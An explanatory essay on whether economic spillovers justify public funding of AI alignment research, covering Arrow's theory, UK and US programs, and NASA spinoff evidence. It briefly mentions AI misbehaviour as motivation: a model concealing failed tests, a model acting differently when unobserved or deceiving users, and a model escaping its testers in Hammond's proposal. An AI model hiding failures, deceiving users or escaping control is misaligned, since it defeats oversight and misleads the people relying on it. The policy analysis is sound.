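# Spillover arguments for publicly funded AI alignment research: what the evidence supports

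## What a spillover is and why it matters for public research money

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including as the systems become more capable. Researchers design training methods, test whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved, and build tools for examining what happens inside a neural network. Alignment is distinct from capability, which is what a system is able to do. For example, a model that writes excellent code but conceals the tests it failed is capable but badly aligned.

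AI companies pay for some alignment research themselves, since a product that ignores instructions sells badly. A government might pay for more because a failure can hurt people who never bought the product, and because a safety method that one developer publishes can protect other developers' customers. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "global public good" to AI safety. Economists use the term for something whose benefits reach people everywhere, whether or not they paid.

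That reason concerns the goal of the research, but advocates of public programs often add a second about its side effects. They say the money will also bring better products, growth and an edge over other countries. Economists call such side effects spillovers. A spillover is a benefit or harm from research that falls on people other than those who pay for it or carry it out. Spillovers are real, and they are the standard economic reason for governments to fund research, but it is harder to tell whether they justify a particular program.

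### Why firms do too little research

The theory dates from the years just after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Richard Nelson opened his 1959 article "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" by calling it "almost trite" to argue that the United States spent too little on basic science. Kantor and Whalley (2023) quote this opening in *Moonshot*, their study of the US space race. Nelson asked how much the country should spend, and under what conditions private spending would fall short.

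Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described the general problem. A firm that does research produces information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Anyone who does buy it can reproduce it at little cost, which destroys the seller's monopoly. Patents solve only part of the problem. In Arrow's example, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. Users of the metal might be made to pay for that knowledge, but another inventor who then tests chemically related metals is also using it, and so is everyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. No workable patent law could make all of them pay.

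Risk further discourages firms from investing in research, because nobody can predict the results from the money spent, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Even when research succeeds, the resulting information costs almost nothing to reuse, so any price above the cost of passing it on excludes somebody who could have used it. Arrow concluded that a free market will underinvest in research, most of all in basic research, whose results serve only as raw material for other research.

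Arrow's claim is that companies will fund too little research, so the existence of alignment teams at AI companies does not refute it. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's report on US government support for computing, points out that knowing there will be some research does not tell us whether there will be enough. Arrow's argument also does not show how large the gap is.

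In some markets, the private return on research can exceed the return to society. Jaffe (1996), in *Economic Analysis of Research Spillovers*, gives the example of two ulcer drugs. Tagamet, introduced in the 1970s, was the first drug to reduce the stomach's production of acid, a large medical advance. Zantac did the same with somewhat fewer side effects and took much of the market. Its maker earned large profits, but a good part of them came at the expense of Tagamet's maker, and Jaffe thought the return to society on developing Zantac might well have been negative. Races to be first can create a similar problem, because releasing a new software application six months before competitors can be worth a great deal to the firm but very little to the public. The National Research Council judged that underinvestment remains the general rule, but it took these cases as a reason to look harder at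 where public research money goes.

Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, still accepted most of his earlier paper, but no longer thought that market failure alone could explain universities and public laboratories. He also gave up the idea that basic research proceeds with no thought of application. Most modern science, including computer science, belongs to fields that exist to solve practical problems, and alignment research looks like one of these fields. Some alignment research will pay for itself inside a company, and Arrow's argument applies most strongly to the part that will not.

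### The spinoff argument is a different argument

Nelson and Arrow make a case for more research in general. Their argument applies to batteries and malaria as much as to AI, so it doesn't justify funding one particular program over another. People who want to defend one program often cite its spinoffs instead, meaning products or techniques that came out of the program but were not its goal. This defense is common for mission-oriented programs, which are large public research efforts organized around one stated goal, such as landing people on the Moon.

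Spinoffs do happen, and some are valuable. Bacteria found around the hot springs of Yellowstone Park contain a heat-stable enzyme that the developers of the polymerase chain reaction needed, a use nobody could have planned. That reaction, which copies pieces of DNA, now underlies much of commercial biotechnology. But the National Research Council noticed a weakness in arguing from such stories. By-products are free only if the program was worth its cost without them. If it wasn't, a direct search for the same products might have been cheaper and quicker. Scientists also tend to tell spinoff stories when their audience doubts that the main goal was worth the money.

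If alignment research is worth funding for the sake of safer AI, the case for it does not depend on better products, which are a bonus. But an advocate who gives better products as the reason for the spending has to show that alignment research is a good way of getting them.

### Four channels

When research money does benefit outsiders, it can do so in several ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

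Other people may use the knowledge after they read the published paper, take the product apart, or learn from a failure. Jaffe observes that when a firm abandons a line of research, its rivals learn that the line is unproductive without paying to find out themselves. Knowledge from basic research spreads widely, but it usually takes a long time to show up in anything people buy.

Users may pay less, or get something better for the same price. But Arrow's analysis implies that an invention can cut production costs without benefiting buyers. Suppose competing firms make a good for $10 and sell it for $10, and an inventor finds a way to make it for $8. The inventor can charge them a royalty of $2 a unit, so the price stays at $10 and the inventor keeps the entire gain. Buyers benefit only when the saving is so large that the inventor earns more by letting the price drop and selling more units.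 This result assumes that the inventor can enforce the royalty perfectly. In practice, Jaffe argues, innovators seldom capture all the advantage of a new product, and the more competition they face, the more of it goes to customers. Either way, customers benefit only if the product reaches the market.

Trained people may take what they know to other jobs. Much of that knowledge is never written down, such as how to culture a particular cell line or build a new kind of laser. The National Research Council regards public funding of university science as, in effect, a subsidy to the companies that later hire the graduates. Knowledge can spread this way even when the project fails. This channel is also the least specific to any one project, because most good research programs train people.

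The last channel is demand. A government that funds research pays for equipment and salaries, and the recipients spend the money again. Economists measure the result with the fiscal multiplier, the extra output that goes with one extra dollar of government spending, whatever the dollar buys. Kantor and Whalley note that a program as large as the space race could raise local output in this way without any technology passing to other firms. Growth around a laboratory is therefore weak evidence that its research had any effect. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, instructs officials not to count multiplier effects as benefits when they compare options, because almost any spending produces them.

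### Measuring what a program adds

The usual measure of the effects of the research itself is the social rate of return, which is the yearly yield of research spending to society as a whole. The private rate of return counts only what the investor earns. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes spillovers as raising the social return without raising the private return. In a 1974 study that Jaffe reviews, Nestor Terleckyj estimated a private return of about 30 percent and a further 20 to 50 percent from productivity gains in the industries that bought from the researching firms. Such estimates rest on correlations, so new scientific opportunities that benefit two neighboring industries at once can look like a spillover from one to the other.

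A high average return on research does not show what one program contributed. That depends on the program's additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have occurred without the public money. Jaffe wrote his analysis for the Advanced Technology Program, a US scheme that helped pay for companies' research, and he told the program that it was "insufficient simply to cite the existence of spillovers." It had to show that the country's research policies worked better with the program than without it. He advised it to look for projects whose social return far exceeds the private return. Programs tend instead to advertise products that made their developers rich, but firms had good reason to fund that kind of project alone.

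Public money can also crowd out other activity, which means it displaces private spending or draws scarce researchers away from other work. The opposite, crowding in, happens when a public project makes private investment more attractive. The UK government tells officials to generally assume that each job a proposal creates will be filled by someone leaving another job. That seems a sensible starting assumption for alignment research, which needs experienced machine-learning researchers.

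The benefit-cost ratio is the present value of a program's additional benefits divided by the present value of its costs. Present value gives later sums less weight than earlier ones. A ratio above one means that the measured benefits exceed the costs.

### How three dollars for every dollar can be a loss

In this invented example, a research program costs $100 million. Some years later, a report credits it with $300 million in sales of products that use its results, and a press release announces a return of three dollars for every dollar spent.

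| Step | Amount ($ million) | Left over ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sales credited to the program | 300 | 300 |
| Sales that would have happened anyway | −120 | 180 |
| Cost of producing the remaining sales | −108 | 72 |
| Lost value of the researchers' other work, beyond their pay | −20 | 52 |
| Cost of the program | −100 | −48 |

The first deduction is for the counterfactual. If some of the companies were already working on similar products and would have sold $120 million worth without help, those sales are not a benefit of the program.

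The second deduction is the cost of producing what was sold. The engineers, computers and electricity used could have produced something else, so not all of the sales revenue is a gain to society. The UK government values such inputs at their opportunity cost, the value of their next best use. At 60 cents for each dollar of sales, the additional $180 million in sales cost $108 million to produce.

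The third is easy to get wrong because the program's cost already includes the researchers' pay. Suppose that pay came to $60 million, and that in their other jobs the same people would have done work worth $80 million to society. Only the $20 million difference should be subtracted. The work can be worth more than the pay because, as Arrow argued, employers capture only part of the value of research. An advocate who relies on spillovers from the program has to allow for spillovers from the work it displaced.

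That leaves $52 million of benefit for $100 million of cost, a loss of $48 million and a benefit-cost ratio of 0.52. Counting the displaced research as a cost instead raises the ratio to 0.60 but doesn't change the loss. If the benefits arrived five years after the spending, the $72 million left after production costs would be worth about $61 million at the UK government's standard discount rate of 3.5 percent a year, and the loss would grow to about $59 million.

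Different guesses would change the result. If only a tenth of the sales would have happened anyway, and production took 40 cents of each dollar, the same program would come out $42 million ahead before discounting. The table also omits some benefits, such as what the products were worth to buyers above the price and what other researchers learned. Under the original guesses, $48 million in uncounted benefits would be enough to break even. It also doesn't show whether the program achieved its goal, which for alignment research would be safer AI. The UK government accepts that a proposal with a benefit-cost ratio below one can still be good value if it has large benefits that nobody can price. The headline ratio of three to one can't show whether the program was worth funding, because it compares sales with spending and leaves out production costs, sales that would have happened anyway, and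 these other benefits.

Any spillover claim depends first on what the program is compared with. Without a comparison, a figure describes activity near the program and may be of little use for judging its effects. It also matters who benefits. Profits taken from a rival are no gain to the country, and a gain to the world may not appear in a national appraisal at all. The UK's guidance normally counts only effects on UK residents, which is a poor fit for a global public good.

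Another question is whether the same money would have done as much good if spent on other research. Arrow argued in 1962 that spending on invention should continue until another dollar there does only as much good as it would elsewhere. He doubted that anyone could calculate this in advance, and thought the best one could do was estimate future returns from past ones.

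## What proposals for public alignment research promise

Most people who want governments to pay for alignment research begin by warning that AI systems may become too capable for anyone to control, and that companies are doing too little about it. Many also promise spillovers, such as better products and wider use of AI. Official announcements and advocates' essays are good evidence of what people promise but poor evidence that it will happen, because the people who write them usually want money or have to defend a decision to spend it.

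### The UK's Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced AI models, leads a grant fund called the Alignment Project. The fund opened in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science could apply for up to £1 million. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors offered venture capital to companies that wanted to sell alignment products. Other backers included Canada's AI safety institute, the AI company Anthropic and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences.

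By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, and the fund had grown to more than £27 million. The UK government announced the first grants, to 60 projects in 8 countries, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the whole fund went to these grants, they averaged about £450,000. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The government did not say how much of the rest came from taxpayers, so the fund's results will not show what public money achieves alone.

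Some of the work is far from being usable in a product. In one project that the AI Security Institute describes, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to AI. They model how a system's behavior adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs that creates.

Ministers said in February that a second round would open in the summer, but it seems to have stalled. By August, the AI Security Institute was saying on its website, in *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026 but still expected to offer other academic grants.

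Even the opening £15 million was a lot for this field. Transformer's news article *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put it at $20 million and estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. But another UK agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had already committed £59 million to a related program called Safeguarded AI.

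The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants to work on two problems: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Neither problem concerns economic growth. Ministers added the promise of economic benefits when they announced the funding. "Solving alignment removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption," the UK government said at the launch, referring to a lack of trust, and it expected the result to maintain Britain's competitive edge. In February it again linked alignment to trust, and trust to the use of systems that raise productivity and shorten medical scans.

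That requires researchers to find methods that work and developers to use them. The public then has to notice and trust AI more, people who trust it more have to use it more, and the extra use has to be worth something. The launch claim also describes what would follow from solving alignment, whereas £27 million funds 60 attempts to solve parts of the problem. Good alignment research can also reduce trust. If a team discovers that a popular model deceives its users, that finding is valuable, and the right response might be to use the model less.

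A competitive edge for Britain is hard to promise because grants go to researchers in eight countries, much of the money comes from American companies, and developers everywhere can adopt any useful method the researchers publish. Wide adoption is good for the world, but it gives Britain an edge only if British firms adopt the method faster, or if something stays in Britain, such as the researchers.

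### Alignment as a way to build better products

Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the software company AE Studio, makes the spillover argument more directly. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025) addresses American policymakers who associate "safety" with compliance costs. They assume an alignment tax, which is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system aligned. Rosenblatt argues that the tax is often negative, because a model that reliably does what its users want is a better product.

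His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. He writes that researchers developed it as an alignment technique to make models less toxic and dangerous. The leading companies then adopted it mostly because it made models better at tasks and conversation.

He compares alignment to the F-16 fighter. Military leaders at first dismissed its designers, who wanted a light, agile aircraft instead of a heavily armed one, but air forces around the world ended up buying it because it won fights. Another version of the essay uses clean energy as the example. Solar power cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30, so people who care nothing about the climate buy it to save money. Both examples show that an apparent constraint can become an advantage, but they can't show that alignment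 will follow the same pattern. A skeptic could as easily cite a safety feature that stayed expensive.

Rosenblatt also lists ten research papers. In one, a small add-on model called Aligner, trained to correct a larger model's answers, made them more helpful as well as less harmful. In another, models that learned to criticize wrong solutions from only about 50,000 examples became better at mathematics than models that learned to imitate right ones.

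Whether the list supports Rosenblatt depends on what counts as alignment research. Several of the papers aim to raise scores in mathematics or planning, and could just as well count as capabilities research. One paper starts from the premise that the tax exists. It reports that averaging a model's internal settings from before and after RLHF preserved more of the abilities that RLHF had eroded, which made the tax smaller but not negative. Rosenblatt accepts that some alignment techniques will impose a tax and that RLHF has serious shortcomings.

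If Rosenblatt is right that most of his ten examples improve AI products, though, companies already have a reason to pay for such work, and a public program is likely to add less. He says that companies use RLHF because competition requires it, and if so, they should also be willing to fund the next technique like it. Meta, for instance, built one of the ten examples itself, a model that finds errors in other models' answers.

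Rosenblatt proposes spending the public money on neglected ideas. He wants programs like those of DARPA, the US defense agency known for funding high-risk research, to test many unorthodox proposals and share partial results openly. Most would fail, but a few might make AI systems much less deceptive and perhaps more capable. This is a better case for public funding, since companies have little reason to pay for risky research that their rivals can copy. But the ten papers are not evidence for it, because they are mostly about techniques with an immediate use. AE Studio does neglected alignment research itself and hopes to expand it with government support.

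He makes three more specific requests. Governments could offer grants, computing credits or preferential contracts to firms that adopt the best alignment methods. Someone should put large numbers of AI agents to work on alignment research, which he thinks would be worthwhile even if only about 1 percent of their output were remotely useful. Computing centers on federal land or with federal funding should reserve part of their capacity for "capability-friendly" alignment research. That last rule would steer public resources toward the work that companies have most reason to do anyway. Officials would also have to distinguish alignment research from ordinary product development, and companies could gain by blurring the two.

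### A Manhattan Project for safety

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, wants public money for nearly the opposite kind of work. In FAI's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), he points out that companies are not racing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on inefficient models that sacrifice performance to be easier to understand. Few researchers outside the companies have full access to large models, and fewer still have the computing power to study them. Hammond calls this a market failure, which is Arrow's argument applied to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

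The project would bring the heads of the leading AI companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. It would build government data centers disconnected from outside networks, where companies would have to collaborate on alignment research and train their riskiest models. Outside scientists could examine large models, and the government would get a secure platform for training its own. Hammond would leave low-risk work alone, and require confidential disclosure, safety testing and outside audits for models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model of the time.

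Hammond bases his case on the danger of powerful AI, which he thinks is greater than that of nuclear weapons unless someone can assure its control. He thinks the government should build models far beyond what companies can afford, so that it learns how they fail years in advance. The side benefits, such as better government software, are minor. The plan could also have a harmful side effect, because it would advance AI capabilities. Hammond admits that it might produce a superintelligence, but he would rather find out under controlled conditions.

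Hammond's budget is now badly out of date. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's dollars, and thought that several billion would let the government see what was coming. Two years later, Chessen and Martell (2025) wrote in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that training one model might cost $100 billion by 2027. At that price, several billion dollars would not put the government ahead. It could still pay for a great deal of interpretability research, which depends more on access to large models than on having the largest one. Hammond also saw a risk of crowding out, and wanted existing alignment organizations to help set the project's priorities or even run it.

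### What critics dislike about the analogy

People have used the Manhattan Project as a model for very different programs. Hammond wanted a program to understand dangerous AI systems. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

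Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, formerly the Defense Department's chief AI officer, object to the commission's version. They argue that AGI would have thousands of uses, unlike an atomic bomb, which has one, so they expect the advantage to go to the country that applies it most widely. They also think a secret military program would concentrate power and frighten the public. They cite nuclear power as a warning, because by their count it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet people associate it with bombs and radiation, and it has spread far more slowly than it might have. They also doubt that the United States would win a race to build data centers and power stations, which China builds quickly.

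Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear comparison helpful in one respect. The American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model that could eventually harm millions. But a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, while a released model does it later, when people misuse it at scale. An isolated data center like the one Hammond proposes would do little about misuse after release. It suits the danger he worries about most, a model that escapes from the people testing it.

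### The Apollo alternative

Chessen and Martell prefer the Apollo program as a model, and their proposal relies on spillovers more than the other proposals do. They credit Apollo with spinoffs, a commercial launch industry and thousands of technical careers. They say a similar AGI program would teach people to use AI, fund alternatives to today's dominant methods, build up national data and energy supplies, and develop uses for AI in education, health care and government.

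Safety and security research is one of the program's seven objectives. It would help to protect expensive models from theft and sabotage, and it would prevent accidents that might reduce public trust in AI and slow its adoption. British ministers make the same argument about trust. Most of the other benefits, such as a new power station, would come from other parts of the program, so they aren't spillovers from alignment research and don't support funding it alone.

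Their spending comparison also needs careful reading. They say the Manhattan and Apollo programs each consumed about 0.4 percent of US output a year, which they equate to $100 billion a year today. Hammond's figure of $24 billion for the whole Manhattan Project is much lower because he adjusted for prices, while they adjusted for the size of the economy, which has grown much more than prices have.

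A "CERN for AI" would be a research center shared by many governments, modeled on the European particle physics laboratory. Some supporters want it to be a safe place to study dangerous systems, while others want it to give Europe the computing power to compete with American companies.

### What the US government has funded

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included a proposal much closer to alignment research. It called for a DARPA program on interpretability, controlling AI systems and making them robust to attack. The stated reason was that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defense or other settings where lives are at stake. The government wanted systems it could rely on for its own work, and didn't justify the program by the risk of catastrophe or by spillovers. Transformer described the plan as a call for funding similar to the Alignment Project, which began a week later.

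In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion to the Genesis Mission (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The program funds the use of AI in scientific research and is not an alignment program. The Energy Department leads it, and it covers 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at Transformer's exchange rate, so the Genesis Mission is roughly 140 times as large.

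The $5 billion will come out of the budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies at a time when total federal research funding is due to fall, so some of it will probably replace spending on other science. The total announced for an alignment program could also include money taken from other science, and the figure alone would not show this.

### Danger comes to the front in late 2026

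In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, as part of a security package that also covered biological threats and cyberattacks. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives mainly economic reasons for the package. The Treasury expected it to reassure investors and help businesses and public services adopt AI.

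Five weeks later Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned about losing control of AI, which he said was approaching the point where systems could build their own successors without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He was drawing on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which said that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

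That is a reason to fund alignment research even if it never improves a product or wins over a customer. But the government did not set aside new money for it. Burnham cited £500 million from the Budget for cyber defenses, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The institute's £120 million is for testing, research and technical standards. Some of this may reach alignment researchers, though ministers promised them no specific share.

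The dangers of AI can also be a reason for measures other than research funding. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and more than a dozen other organizations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate about risks they called catastrophic and plausibly existential. They asked for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits, but not for research money (ARI, 2026). Research and regulation can support each other, since auditors need reliable tests that someone has to invent. Still, anyone who cites danger as a reason to fund research has to show that research would reduce it, and that additional money would do more for research than for enforcement.

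### The claims and how to test them

The table separates the claimed benefits by who gains, because one program rarely delivers all of them. For example, a method that a company can keep to itself may improve its products without protecting anyone else's customers, but if every developer can copy the method, it may make the world safer without giving any country an edge.

| Claim | Mechanism | Beneficiary | Evidence that would test it |
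|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes less dangerous | Researchers find methods that still work on more capable systems, and developers use them | People everywhere, including those who never use AI | Fewer serious failures in independent tests, and signs that developers would not have had the methods as soon without the program |
| Governments get early warning | Researchers study risky models in secure facilities | Governments and the public | Dangerous behavior that these researchers find before companies do, set against any capabilities the work advances |
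| Products improve | Alignment methods make models more accurate or better at following instructions | Developers and their customers | The same model with and without the method, and a reason to think companies would not have paid for it |
| More people adopt AI | Safer systems earn trust, and trust leads to use | AI companies, users and employers | Changes in use after a real safety improvement, compared with similar groups that did not get it |
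| The country becomes more competitive | Domestic firms apply the results first, or researchers stay in the country | Domestic firms and workers | Gains relative to foreign firms that can read the same papers |
| Spinoffs appear | Other industries reuse the techniques, or researchers start companies | Other firms and their customers | Products that depend on the program's results and would otherwise have come later or not at all |
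| The field grows | Grants draw in and train new researchers | The researchers and their later employers | Careers of grant winners compared with those of applicants who narrowly missed out, including the work they gave up |

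## Spinoff lists and case histories

Evidence for spinoffs usually begins as a list. NASA, the US space agency, started the best-known list in the early 1970s, when it wanted a report for congressional budget hearings. The public took an interest, and since 1976 the agency has published the stories in an illustrated annual called *Spinoff*. NASA lists the annual's first purpose as "a convincing justification for the continued expenditure of NASA funds."

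BryceTech's *NASA Socio-Economic Impacts* (2013), a report written for the agency, estimates that NASA produces about 1,600 new technologies a year, of which *Spinoff* profiles about 50. NASA picks those 50 because a company did something noteworthy with them. Such a list can show that a product exists and that NASA contributed to it. Measuring what the products are worth requires asking the companies about their sales and adding up the answers.

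### Nearly $22 billion

The Chapman Research Group, a Colorado consulting firm, did this for NASA in 1989. It took 441 cases from the *Spinoff* reports of 1978 to 1986 and contacted more than 400 companies, according to the UNITEX Network's *Study Identifies Economic Benefits from NASA Technology Spinoffs* (1989). In 259 cases it obtained or worked out a figure for sales or savings, mostly from estimates by company officials. These came to $21.3 billion in sales and $316 million in savings, which NASA (1989) broke down by use. The averages in the last column are calculated from those figures.

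| Use | Cases with a figure | Sales and savings ($ million) | Average per case ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transportation | 18 | 10,004 | 556 |
| Industrial | 107 | 5,835 | 55 |
| Medical | 31 | 2,034 | 66 |
| Other | 13 | 1,665 | 128 |
| Consumer products | 18 | 1,279 | 71 |
| Public safety | 16 | 348 | 22 |
| Communication and data processing | 32 | 223 | 7 |
| Energy | 13 | 219 | 17 |
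| Environmental | 11 | 39 | 4 |
| All | 259 | 21,647 | 84 |

Eighteen transportation cases supplied almost half the money, so the total depends heavily on how much of those sales NASA deserves credit for.

It is also a total of sales, before production costs. Chapman estimated the federal income tax on these sales at $356 million. At the 46 percent top rate of the early 1980s, that would correspond to about $770 million of profit, or less than four cents on each dollar of sales. This is a better guide than $22 billion to what the companies gained, though buyers may also have benefited if the products were worth more to them than they paid. Chapman also projected 352,000 jobs created or kept, but it derived them from the same sales, so counting them as a separate benefit would be double counting.

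Chapman did not subtract what the companies would have sold anyway. It had only their opinions about how much NASA's technology had mattered.

Even among the 441 stories that NASA had chosen to publish, 73 produced no sales or savings that the company acknowledged, according to NASA's table (its text implies 99). The sample excluded technologies that no company ever picked up. In *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*, a review from the mid-1980s, the economist Henry Hertzfeld complained that analysts usually select only the "winners." He reported that of 3,512 patents NASA owned in the 1970s, companies had put 54 to commercial use, about 1.5 percent.

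Hertzfeld thought the rate looked worse than it was, because NASA patents inventions for many reasons besides their commercial prospects and doesn't hear about every use. About 21 percent of the inventions for which contractors asked to keep the rights reached commercial use. Commercial use here means only that somebody put the invention on sale or used it in production, even if it lost money.

NASA anticipated the obvious criticism by saying that the study might reveal only a fraction of the real value. The 1989 announcement estimated that NASA technology had 20,000 to 30,000 applications. The study surely left out some value, but multiplying Chapman's average by 20,000 would be a mistake, because the applications nobody wrote up are probably worth much less than the ones in the magazine.

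A later survey suggests that stricter questions make the total much less certain. In 2011 NASA asked companies featured in *Spinoff* about their revenue. Nearly 200 replied, but BryceTech could derive a yearly figure from only 39 of the replies. The median was $1 million. BryceTech thought the total for all spinoffs might be anywhere from $100 million to more than $1 billion a year, when NASA's budget was about $18 billion. It also pointed out that the surveyed companies were in *Spinoff* because they had been successful.

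### Ten cents on the dollar

John Pike, a space policy analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, thought the Chapman study supported the opposite conclusion from the one NASA drew. Pike (1995), in *NASA Technological Spinoff Fables*, pointed out that Chapman attributed only about $5 billion to products, processes or companies that would not have existed without NASA's technology. NASA had contributed something to the other cases, worth about $16 billion, but perhaps only a small percentage of the sales. Commercial aircraft made up more than $10 billion of that $16 billion.

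NASA does aeronautical research to improve aircraft, so better airliners aren't spinoffs by the usual definition. Pike compared the $10 billion with the roughly $2.5 billion NASA spent on aeronautics from 1978 to 1986 and found the result respectable. He then compared the $5 billion of true spinoffs with NASA's whole budget for those years, more than $54 billion, and got a return of about ten cents on the dollar. Advocates had been claiming returns of $7 to $23 per dollar, and Chase Econometrics had calculated the higher figure.

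Pike's explanation was that industry is seldom short of new technology. Engineers can build far more things than people will buy, as quadraphonic sound systems and Betamax video recorders showed. He also cited a 1990 German patent study by Ulrich Schmoch and colleagues, who found very little spinoff from highly specialized space projects. Most supposed spinoffs had several sources inside and outside the space program, and many of the standard examples went back to the 1960s.

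Pike's ten cents is hardly better measured than the $22 billion. He also counted sales as benefits, which makes NASA look better, but he divided the sales from one magazine's stories by the cost of the entire agency. Some of the technologies came from money NASA had spent before 1978. He also counted the cost of the space shuttle and the planetary probes against the spinoffs, as if the missions had no value of their own, which is fair only in reply to someone who defends the missions by their spinoffs. His closing claim that NASA did about 100 times worse than the commercial economy doesn't fit with his own statement that commercial research typically returns about 20 percent. His division of the total into $5 billion and $16 billion is much more reliable, because it came from Chapman.

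NASA's defenders have generally responded to such criticism by pointing to benefits that company sales leave out. Hertzfeld's later study, *Measuring the Returns to NASA Life Sciences Research and Development*, found $1.5 billion of value added in 15 companies, and another $200 million of private research stimulated by NASA's work. Value added is sales minus the cost of purchased materials and services, which makes it a more careful measure than Chapman's. Hertzfeld called the estimate conservative because it excluded gains to users, such as patients who avoided surgery. Sales do miss those gains, but we still can't tell from 15 companies what NASA's life sciences research typically produces.

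Officials tend to drop the caveats when they repeat the numbers. In 2016 NASA's chief scientist said on the radio that every dollar spent on the agency returned four to the economy. Keith Cowing, a former NASA biologist who edits the website NASA Watch, writes in *NASA Cannot Answer a Simple Basic Question on Its Value* (2016) that he asked for the source and had no answer three weeks later. One of his readers found a 2011 NASA paper with a warning that it and all earlier studies of the subject had relied on "limited and carefully selected data samples."

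### Tang, Teflon and Velcro

Tang, Teflon and Velcro, three of the products people most often credit to the space program, did not come from it. General Foods developed Tang, a powdered orange drink, in 1957 and had it in supermarkets by 1959, three years before John Glenn tried it in orbit. An inventor at DuPont created Teflon in 1938, and Velcro was invented in Switzerland in the 1940s. NASA, which bought all three products and made them famous, says on its website that it did not invent them.

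NASA has not always been so careful. In its 1989 report, it said that Black & Decker had derived its cordless tools from those Apollo astronauts used to collect lunar samples. But the company had unveiled its first cordless tool in 1961, before it did any work for NASA. NASA now makes the more modest claim that later work on the lunar drill led to some battery-powered medical instruments and a small vacuum cleaner, the Dustbuster.

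Dates are enough to settle cases like Tang, but credit for magnetic resonance imaging is harder to assign. NASA didn't invent it, but its Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed digital image processing in the 1960s to sharpen pictures of the Moon, and medical scanners use techniques of that kind. There is no obvious way to decide how much of a scan's value to credit to NASA. An evaluator of alignment research would have the same difficulty with any method that also came partly from ordinary product development.

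### The market for early microchips

The best case for a large space-age spillover is the integrated circuit, a single piece of silicon that holds many transistors and the connections between them. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented it in 1958 and 1959 with company money, but the government can claim to have been the first serious customer. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype Apollo guidance computer would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) quotes the analyst Anna Slomovic, who credits those two decisions with moving the circuits into large-scale production.

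The sales figures below come from the website History of Computer Communications, and the average prices from John Tilton's 1971 book *International Diffusion of Technology*.

| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | Federal purchases ($ million) | Federal share | Average price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | $18.50 |
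| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | $2.33 |

Early manufacturers threw away many of the circuits they made because a speck of dust could ruin one. As they made more, they learned to waste fewer, so a buyer who would pay $50 for a circuit was also paying for them to learn. As the price fell, other customers began to buy circuits, and their purchases rose from nothing in 1962 to $197 million in 1968.

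The government's needs affected quality too. Nobody could replace a faulty circuit on the way to the Moon, so the computer's designers tested the parts severely, and manufacturers had good reason to find out why any failed. In the mid-1960s, engineers reported that the circuits in Apollo computers had run for 19 million hours with two failures, one of which happened when someone moved the computer.

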